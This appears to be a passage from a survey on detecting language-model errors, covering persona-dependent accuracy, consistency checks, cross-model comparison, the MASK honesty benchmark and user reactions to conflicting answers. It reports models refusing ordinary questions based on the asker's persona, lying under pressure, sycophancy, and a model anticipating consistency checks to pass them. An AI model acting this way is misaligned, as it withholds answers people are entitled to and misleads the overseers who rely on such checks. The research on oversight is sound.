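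| PubMedQA, Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 31.4 | 29.4 |
| PubMedQA, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 41.4 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 3 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

Sonnet 3 lost more than a quarter of its right answers to trivia questions, and more than half of those to biomedical ones, when the asker was given a random persona. Many of the lost answers were refusals. When a Colombian swimmer asked which boat builder invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question didn't seem related to the swimmer's background. When a safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece's), the model declined to help with illegal activities. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a random persona had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model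 replied that it didn't know something it had answered for an anonymous asker, and in 206 it refused because the question was irrelevant to the asker.

As in tests with reworded questions, the tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A refusal leaves the safecracker without an answer, but it doesn't give him a false belief, and he can see that something is wrong.

The contrast between sceptical and credulous askers is more relevant to whether errors stay hidden, because a sceptic is more likely to check an answer and complain. On trivia, Sonnet 3 was right 78% of the time for sceptics and 49% for people described as believing whatever they read. It often lectured the credulous askers on critical thinking instead of answering. Sonnet 3.5 was right 91% of the time for sceptics and 92% for credulous askers. But on SimpleQA it was right only about half as often for either group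 as for an anonymous asker, so its accuracy still depended on who was asking. The personas also differed in more than their credulity. In one published example, the sceptic is a medical historian who demands primary sources and the credulous asker is a casual reader of Wikipedia.

On the biomedical questions, personas that fitted the question raised accuracy significantly for three of the six models, by 7 points for Sonnet 3. A model may answer better when the asker seems to work in the field, but the persona's description can also give away part of the answer. For example, one persona who asks where Aschoff studied is writing a thesis about research "in German universities", which narrows the answer to Germany. A tester could check for this by including the same facts in a question from an anonymous asker and seeing whether accuracy rises by as much.

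All the figures in the table come from tests in which Akpinar and colleagues instructed the models to act as an objective assistant and answer questions accurately and clearly. Adding this instruction reduced the change in SimpleQA accuracy caused by a random persona from 22% to 0.3% of the original accuracy for Sonnet 3.5, and from 89% to 58% for Sonnet 3. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a tester who wants to know how a product behaves should use the product's actual instructions. The six models are also well behind current ones, so the study is more useful as a method than as a guide to how often today's models make these mistakes.

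### Which askers get more errors

If a model makes more mistakes for people who can't recognize them, errors will last longer than its overall accuracy suggests. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 askers are experts, and each has a 4% chance of catching a wrong answer if they get one. If the model gives everyone the wrong answer 20% of the time, the chance that at least one expert catches it is 33%. If it gives experts the wrong answer only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 18%, even if everyone else still gets it 20% of the time.

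Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model can be less accurate for some askers than for others. They placed short biographies of the asker before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the asker had little education or wasn't a native English speaker than when there was no biography. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for askers with little education, but GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant. Results were worst for askers with both disadvantages.

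Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no information about the asker. It replied to one of them that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is part of the cause, because raters who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. They also warn that a language model wrote many of the biographies and may have produced caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect.

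More recent studies point in the same direction but measure different things. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 models requests for help with writing, in English of varying fluency. Improving one aspect of the request, such as its organization or vocabulary, by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by between 0.04 and 0.14 points out of five. Going from the worst score to the best on one aspect would therefore gain at most about 0.4 points. The effect is small, and it concerns the quality of the writing rather than the truth of any assertion.

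The language of the question can also affect accuracy. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, on Nigerian statistics. The six leading models were most accurate in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo, then Yorùbá. A demographer in Lagos who checks a model in English may therefore overestimate its reliability for a farmer who asks the same question in Yorùbá.

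Experts can also receive less information than other people. In the spring of 2026, Yousefi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. Each persona asked four questions about quitting smoking, five times each. A program checked the answers for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement and withdrawal symptoms. Five of the six models gave experts fewer of these than they gave novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet, whose answers covered an average of 4.2 kinds of fact for novices and 2.7 for experts. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more.

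A retired pharmacist probably knows about nicotine patches, so a model might reasonably leave out what it tells novices about them. But if that information is wrong, the pharmacist can't notice the error. This differs from what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, because experts here get fewer assertions rather than more accurate ones. Both patterns, though, make errors less likely to reach someone who would recognize them.

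The largest differences in the smoking study were between age groups. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to people aged 40 or 68. Some of that difference is appropriate, because American regulators haven't approved these medicines for adolescents and official guidance doesn't recommend them. Yousefi and colleagues added an instruction called a factual floor, which lists the core facts every user should get and lets the model adapt everything else. It narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. But it did so by requiring the models to name the medicines to teenagers too, so the researchers conclude that the list should take age into account. The instruction also raised the number of facts in some models' answers and lowered it in others', so a company needs to test it on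 its own model.

### Do invented askers predict what real users see?

Real people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot the way a tester might, with a line like "I'm a credulous person who believes everything on Wikipedia". A chatbot's information about them comes mostly from what they have asked before. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came closer to real use by taking 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots and placing each one before the same set of questions about health, law, benefits, pay and politics. The correct answers didn't depend on who was asking.

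Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to just under half of the medical questions. On factual questions about politically charged subjects such as climate change, the two models tested leaned towards conservative answers for older people and liberal ones for younger people. The answers differed in what they asserted, so some users must have been more likely than others to get a wrong one. However, the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. The figure of just under half therefore doesn't measure how often a Black and a White user would read different answers to ordinary questions.

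For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 800 users, half with ChatGPT accounts and half with Gemini accounts. The participants logged in, pasted in 13 prompts and sent back the answers. The researchers also gave the prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the interface that programmers use, where the model receives no information about the asker. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers from that interface and in 35% of the answers that users received.

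Answers also varied on questions with a right answer, not just on recommendations, where variation is fairly harmless. On one multiple-choice medical question, the answers given to real users included all four options, while repeated requests without a user produced fewer. Wang and colleagues picked the question because its answers already varied, so it can't show how common such variation is.

The study also tested whether simulated users would have predicted these results. Two of the simulation methods put parts of other people's conversations before the prompt, and the third gave the model a written profile. For recommendations, the profiles tended to produce even more variety than real users saw, while the borrowed conversations produced less. On the medical question, only the profiles came close to covering all the options, but the model gave the right answer more often with them than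 it did for real users. Invented profiles can thus exaggerate some differences and understate others in the same study, so a tester shouldn't use them to estimate how many real users are affected.

It is also unclear how much of the variation among the 800 users came from personalization. A chat app adds its own instructions to the model's input and may use different settings from the programmers' interface, so answers could differ even if the app knew nothing about the person. The twin accounts of Hannák and colleagues would help. Each time a participant asked a question, a new account in the same app could ask it twice. If the new account's two answers disagreed with each other as often as the participant's answer disagreed with either of them, personalization would not be the cause.

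Memory should be tested separately, because most of the studies above use only a sentence or two about the asker, while a real profile may draw on months of conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models generally agreed with users more when given this context. The increase, which a test with memory switched off would not have shown, was largest when the context was a stored profile.

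A company or hospital can run such a test with a few dozen volunteers. Each volunteer asks every question four times, twice with memory on and twice in a mode that neither reads nor stores it. Comparing answers from the same setting measures the noise, and comparing answers across settings shows what memory adds. Because each volunteer serves as their own control, it doesn't matter that they differ in age, job and dialect. The list of questions has to be short. Wang and colleagues limited theirs to 13 because participants in their pilot study dropped out of longer surveys. A practical compromise is to test the model on thousands of questions with invented askers first. The volunteers then ask the dozen or so questions on which the answers differed most, along with a few on which they didn't differ at all.

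## Using contradictions to find errors

Suppose a ministry of agriculture asks a model how likely drought is to ruin next year's wheat harvest and gets 60%. Nobody at the ministry can judge that figure, and the harvest is a year away. But if a colleague asks the model how likely it is that drought won't ruin the harvest and gets 50%, the ministry knows today that at least one of the answers is wrong, because the two chances must add up to 100%.

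An overseer can use contradictions to catch errors without knowing any of the right answers, as long as she knows a rule that the right answers must obey. This is most useful for long-range forecasts and for subjects on which the model outperforms anyone available to check it.

### How a broken rule exposes an error

Let p be the best estimate anyone could make of the chance that drought ruins the harvest. The model's first answer is off by |0.6 − p|. Its second answer implies a 50% chance of ruin, so it is off by |0.5 − p|. At least one answer must be off by 0.05 or more, because both are off by exactly 0.05 if p is 0.55, and at least one is off by more if p is anything else. Both could be much further off, for example if p is 0.1.

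The contradiction would also cost money. Someone who trusted both figures should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if drought ruins the harvest, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both would cost $1.10 and return $1 either way.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a general way to oversee models whose answers people can't judge. Software engineers had long tested ordinary programs by similar means. In the paper's notation, P is a relation between questions and Q is the relation that must then hold between their true answers. A model f is consistent if

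P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. For example, if a team must survive the group stage to win a tournament, its chance of surviving the group stage can't be lower than its chance of winning. The simplest check is to ask the same question in different words and see whether the answer changes. A model can pass any number of these checks and still be wrong.

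### Chess, forecasts and court cases

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where computers have long been far better than people. A grandmaster can't reliably correct a top program's evaluation of a position, but a beginner knows that the evaluation shouldn't change if White and Black swap places. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board shouldn't change the evaluation either. And if a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change either player's chances.

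Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions without pawns. Playing a forced move (the only legal one) changed it by that much in about 0.01% of 400,000 positions from real games. These failures are rare but serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

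Random testing is a slow way to find such failures. A search program that kept altering positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many severe ones. Letting Leela search eight times as many moves before each rating reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

For forecasting, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a set of 380 questions in 1,220 variants. Most came from an existing collection, and the researchers wrote the rest, partly with GPT-4's help. The table gives the share of cases in which each model's answers broke a rule by more than the researchers' threshold for a strong violation.

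| Rule | Example | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Women will, or won't, hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | Two wordings of a question about banana exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities move in only one direction | The 100-metre world record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
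| Conditional chances fit together (Bayes' rule) | See below | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Checking a model's estimates against Bayes' rule takes four questions. Suppose a model gives drought a 20% chance, and a poor harvest a 50% chance if there is a drought. The chance of both is then 10%. If the model also gives a poor harvest a 25% chance, and drought an 80% chance if the harvest is poor, the chance of both is 20%. These two results should be equal, so at least one of the four estimates must be wrong.

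GPT-4 improved greatly on every rule except Bayes' rule, which the researchers took as a sign that complicated checks may keep exposing errors in better models. But the figures exaggerate the contrast. For negation, a violation counted as strong when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap before applying the same threshold, so a gap of just over 4 points was enough.

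The researchers sent the same question four times in identical words and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Court decisions are hard to check for errors because lawyers disagree about them. But nobody thinks committing more crimes should make it easier to get bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the records of 1,560 American suspects, along with versions of each record that were clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

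The researchers also trained a smaller model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a random fact in a case seldom changed the prediction. When they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. A tester who rewords facts at random could conclude that such a model is reliable even though many of its decisions depend on how one fact is worded.

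### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models that contradict themselves less are more accurate. They tested eight models against ten consistency rules, using questions with known outcomes that were settled after the models' training data ended.

They scored each contradiction by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts, under a standard set of betting rules. Such a bet is called arbitrage. For the negation rule, if a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

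−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 60% and 50% miss that total by 10 points and get an inconsistency score of 0.01, which the researchers used as their threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss by 10 points, but they score 0.057, nearly six times as much. The higher score seems right, because the first forecast leaves an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second leaves 1%. An insurer who relied on the wrong one could charge about a tenth of the proper premium.

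OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and the paraphrase check on 56%.

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04. On the market questions, models that violated a rule about conditional probabilities more often also tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.71 on a set of questions generated from news articles.

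The negation rule was a poor guide. The correlation between breaking it and forecasting error was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke the rule more tended to forecast slightly better. For all ten rules together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam had only slightly lower correlations with forecasting error, 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may exist because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The researchers also tested too few forecasters to show that the link holds in general.

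Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. For example, if the model gave a probability of 0.6 that an event would happen and 0.5 that it wouldn't, such a system might change these to 0.55 and 0.45. The system broke the rule it was adjusting for less often, but it didn't reliably forecast better or obey the other consistency rules. Consistency isn't enough to make forecasts useful, since a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly without showing which events are more likely.

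### Why each answer needs a separate conversation

Suppose the ministry asks both its questions in one conversation. After putting the chance of a ruined harvest at 60%, the model can answer the second question by subtracting that from 100%. The two answers will then pass the check even if both are badly wrong.

A result from computer science shows how much this matters. Suppose a wall has 20 switches, some of which control a lamp. Flipping a connected switch turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. With all the switches down, the lamp is off. An electrician gives the owner a table showing whether the lamp is on or off for each of the 1,048,576 possible settings. The owner doesn't know which switches are connected and wants to find out whether the table is any good.

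She picks two settings at random, x and y, and works out a third, z, in which a switch is up if it is up in exactly one of the other two. In a correct table, the lamp is on at z if it is on at exactly one of x and y. This holds because a switch that is up in both x and y would flip the lamp twice, and two flips cancel out. Mathematicians write on as 1 and off as 0, call any table that always obeys the rule linear, and write the rule as

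f(z) = f(x) + f(y),

where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

This is the linearity test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in 1990. In her lecture slides, Raskhodnikova defines a table's distance from linear as the share of entries that would have to change to make it linear. *Sublinear Algorithms* includes a theorem that if this distance is at least ε, at least a fraction ε of random checks will fail. O'Donnell (2021) credits the short proof of such a bound to Bellare, Coppersmith, Håstad, Kiwi and Sudan, who improved on the original analysis.

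If the table is at distance 0.1 from every linear function, each check has at least a 10% chance of exposing the fault. The chance that 30 checks all miss it is at most 0.9³⁰, about 4.2%. After those checks, the owner has looked up at most 90 of more than a million entries, and she still doesn't know which switches control the lamp.

Now suppose the electrician has no table and answers by telephone. The owner asks about x and then y, and he makes up both answers. When she asks about z, he adds those answers together and passes the test. He can do this 30 times or 30,000 times without knowing anything about the lamp.

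The table works because the electrician had to write down every entry before he knew which ones the owner would compare. A person who forgot each question after answering it would be in the same position, since his answer could depend only on the current question. The same is true of a language model in a new conversation with no stored memory, apart from the randomness in how it generates text.

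Questioning several answerers separately has the same effect. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to study proofs in which a checker with little computing power questions two powerful provers that can't communicate with each other. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, like suspects who prepare an alibi before the police put them in different rooms.

For example, two provers claim that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries share one. The checker asks each prover for the colour of one country. She names either the same country to both, in which case their answers must match, or two neighbours, in which case their answers must differ. A single prover who heard both questions could say "red" twice or "red" and "blue", as required. Separated provers can't do this, so if the map needs four colours, any strategy they agree on fails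 for at least one pair of questions. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders has 170 pairs, so about 510 random rounds give a 95% chance of catching them.

Researchers at OpenAI met the same problem in 2019 when they staged debates between people. An honest debater and a dishonest one argued for different answers, and a judge who wasn't an expert chose between them. The dishonest debater could often win by using a word in two senses. For instance, they might argue that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). If the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice, the dishonest debater can change what "between" means.

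The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which had not seen the objection. If the copy is asked whether "between" includes the endpoints, it can't tailor its answer to the objection. If it says yes, the argument counts 5 twice, and if it says no, there are only two primes between 0 and 5. With human debaters, the team approximated this by having a partner answer in place of the earlier copy. Cross-examination doesn't stop a dishonest debater from building an argument so long and complicated that nobody finds the flaw in it.

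An overseer using contradictions should therefore ask each question in a new conversation, with memory switched off and no mention of the other questions. She also has to watch for less obvious connections, such as a file or database where the model may read what it wrote in an earlier conversation. Follow-up questions in the same conversation can still help her understand an answer, but agreement among the answers is much weaker evidence.

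A model can guess what the check will be even when the questions are asked in separate conversations. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin each answer by working out the opposite question and then to answer both. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, even though the questions were still sent separately. But violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. An overseer should therefore check several rules and keep some of them secret from the developers.

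### Errors that never produce a contradiction

A rule can only show that answers contradict each other, and wrong answers are sometimes consistent with each other. For example, if an electrician writes a perfect table for the wrong lamp, the table will pass every check.

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with only one possible wrong answer, and each question is asked in three wordings. The first model's errors are independent across wordings, so its three answers are all right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and they disagree the other 63% of the time. The second model's errors depend only on the question. It gets 70% of the questions right in every wording and the other 30% wrong in every wording, so it never contradicts itself.

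The table adds a third model that is also right 70% of the time. It gets 20% of the questions wrong however they are worded, and on the others each wording has an independent 12.5% chance of a wrong answer.

| Kind of error | Wordings disagree | All three wrong | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Fixed by the question | 0% | 30% | 30% |
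| Mixed | 26% | 20% | 27% |

An overseer who trusts unanimous answers does well with the first model and gains nothing with the second. The third produces many contradictions, which might persuade her that the check is working, yet more than a quarter of its unanimous answers are wrong. Adding more wordings of each question wouldn't help much. With ten wordings, the first model would almost never be unanimously wrong, but the second still would be on 30% of the questions.

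Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such self-consistent errors are. They put science and trivia questions to nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so contradictions would expose a smaller share of their mistakes.

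The researchers also tested methods for detecting wrong answers automatically. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. One popular method asks the same question repeatedly and measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. On science questions to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The low score follows almost by definition, since the model repeats its self-consistent errors. More surprisingly, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, which doesn't rely on repetition, also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.92 for inconsistent ones. This suggests that the model's processing is more like its processing of right answers when it is consistently wrong than when its errors vary.

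Tan and colleagues always used the same wording, so some of these errors might change if someone reworded the question. But research on prompt multiplicity, described earlier, found that some wrong answers persisted even when the prompt changed.

More recent models have the same problem when they act as agents, taking several steps and using tools to complete a task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B answer 200 questions by searching for and reading documents. Each model tried each question ten times, in separate sessions with tools that kept no record of earlier attempts. Mehta counted a model as consistent on a question if its ten attempts used at most two different sequences of steps.

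Overall, the models were right on 82% to 87% of the questions on which they were consistent, but on only 41% to 65% of those on which they used four or more sequences. Disagreement between attempts also predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence, which did little better than guessing. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three attempts agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, though this left about 40% to 45% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose by only about 1 point.

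On the 36 hardest questions, consistency was a much weaker sign that an answer was correct. Models were consistent in 61 cases, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of those wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases. A high error rate was expected, since these questions counted as hard because the models usually got them wrong. With more lenient scoring, the models were still 9 to 16 points more accurate on hard questions when they were consistent. Even so, an overseer who accepted those consistent answers would have been wrong more often than right.

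The models also differed in the share of their errors that repeating a question could expose. Claude, the most accurate of the four, gave consistent answers to 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama.

### Asking a different model

A second model can contradict an error that the first one always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On the rest, Llama gave a different answer at least some of the time, so comparing the two models could have revealed a conflict. This is encouraging, given the worry that companies train their models on much the same data. But the result covers only one pair of models, and the second was five times the size of the first.

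Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper way to compare models, in which the second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own. It reads the first model's answer, and the software records how probable it finds each word or part of a word. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of these pieces and pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to piece t. If an answer is a single piece to which the second model gives a probability of 0.5, the score is 2. If the probability is 0.02, the score is 50. In the paper's example, a Llama model states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives "1942" a low probability. The right year is 1941.

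On a multiple-choice exam, this method separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The largest gain came when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from a different developer. The AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing. In this test, a larger ability gap between the models didn't improve detection, so a company may not need a stronger model to check the one it uses.

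A stronger second model did help on trivia questions, presumably because it has to know facts that the first one lacks. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia, where the two were almost equally accurate, the score fell to 0.42. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. If both models wrongly give London as the place where Anne Redpath died, the second will not flag the first one's answer.

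Their results also favour having the second model answer the question itself and checking whether the answers match, if the overseer has the resources to do so. This more obvious method scored 0.90 on school mathematics problems, compared with 0.62 for cross-model perplexity. The two methods were nearly equal on the multiple-choice exam. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the scores may not carry over to the leading models.

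### Telling lies from ignorance

A contradiction shows that a model is wrong somewhere, but not why. Suppose an estate agent in London uses a chatbot to sell "the house where Anne Redpath died", and it wrongly tells a buyer that she died in London. The chatbot may lack the correct information, or it may give the correct answer to anyone who isn't buying the house. Giving it better information would help only in the first case.

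*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated these cases by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answer under pressure. People wrote 1,500 situations in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as protecting an employer's reputation. Each model responded to the situation and, separately, answered a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes/no facts, it also answered two indirect questions. The researchers treated the neutral answers as the model's belief if they all agreed. Otherwise, they recorded that the model had no belief, so its response couldn't count as a lie.

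Applied to the chatbot and the house, the method would give these results:

| Neutral answers | Answer to the buyer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh every time | Edinburgh | Honest and accurate |
| Edinburgh every time | London | A lie |
| London every time | London | Honest but mistaken |
| London every time | Edinburgh | A lie, although the statement is true |
| Sometimes Edinburgh, sometimes London | Either | No belief, so no lie |
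| Edinburgh every time | Avoids the question | Evasion |

The method tests whether a model's answer stays the same, because pressure from an employer doesn't change where Redpath died. It also distinguishes concealment from self-consistent errors, such as when a model wrongly tells everyone that Redpath died in London.

Among the models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the situations, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and they tended to lie more. These lying rates make the models look more honest than they were, because evasion and having no belief don't count as lies. No model shown was openly honest in more than 46% of the situations.

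It is hard to decide what counts as a lie, so the rates in the table are uncertain. In MASK, a language model identifies the claim each response makes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. At that level of disagreement, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which lied in 28% of the situations, means very little. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

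Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 kinds of situation, including some from MASK. They first identified lies by simple signs, such as a model changing its answer after the user expressed an opinion. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. In one setting, where models judged claims presented as the user's own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

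Many of the supposed lies were probably random changes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure. If a tester asks once neutrally and once under pressure, the model will answer right and then wrong 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and the tester may record a lie each time. Asking the neutral question three times, as MASK does, reduces this rate only to 7.3%. If the tester also asks three times under pressure and counts a lie only when all three answers are wrong, the rate falls to 0.07%. The tester can also use McNemar's test to check whether the model changes from right to wrong under pressure more often than from wrong to right.

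Repeating a question can't settle what a model believes while it plays a role. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a model that acts as a drug company's spokesperson and blames a recall on faulty packaging, when the real concern was contamination. The model may be lying, or the instructions may have changed what it treats as true while it plays the part. Pressure that includes new evidence, such as a death certificate, can also give a model a good reason to change its answer, so Ren and colleagues excluded such situations.

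Hopkins and colleagues then tried to train models to recognize lies. The average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Asking a large model, Qwen3-235B, worked better. It scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. But that score measures agreement with the researchers' labels, and they write that they find it difficult to trust even the best of those labels.

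## What people do when answers conflict

A computer program can flag every contradiction it is built to find, but a person who reads two conflicting answers may miss the conflict or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Someone told both that Anne Redpath died in London and that she died in Edinburgh could look it up. They could also keep the answer they already believed, ask a third time and go with the majority, or stop trusting the chatbot even when it is right.

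### Rejecting wrong answers

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The answer is the United Kingdom, but only about a fifth of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. After giving a first answer, each participant read one, two or three passages that ChatGPT had written and the researchers had edited. Some passages named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. They then answered again without looking anything up.

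Inconsistency made people less likely to switch to the model's answer. When there was only one passage, or all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people (95%) whose first answer differed from the model's switched to it. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority's answer.

Error-checking by many readers depends on people who start with the right answer and keep it after reading a wrong one. Nineteen participants started with the right answer and read passages that named only Germany, and one of them (5%) kept it. When one passage in three named the United Kingdom, 5 of 16 (31%) kept it. In groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

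The result also suggests that uniform errors may be hard to catch, because nearly everyone who could have objected deferred to the model. Some of the 19 had probably guessed, and a real expert might be more stubborn. The final question was part of a reading-comprehension test, so some participants may have reported what the passages said rather than what they believed.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect when a single response contradicted itself. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. One response stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about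 half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT had written for wrong answers. They didn't plant the contradictions or assign them at random, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Each contradiction also appeared within one response, where a reader can see both halves at once. It is much harder to compare two answers when they reach different people, or the same person a week apart.

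About 70% of participants accepted the wrong answer even with the contradiction on the screen. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, about 73% accepted it, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. An earlier study by Si and colleagues also found that inconsistent explanations can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues point out that it had only 16 participants per condition.

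### Rejecting right answers as well

A warning that makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally is of little use when the model is usually right. In the Nobel experiment, 36 of 38 people who began with a wrong answer switched to the correct one, the United Kingdom, when every passage they read named it. When one of the three passages named Germany instead, 27 of 38 switched. The dissenting passage reduced agreement with the majority by 24 percentage points when the majority was right and by 26 points when it was wrong. The evidence is stronger for the drop in agreement with a right majority, because a difference that large in these bigger groups would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

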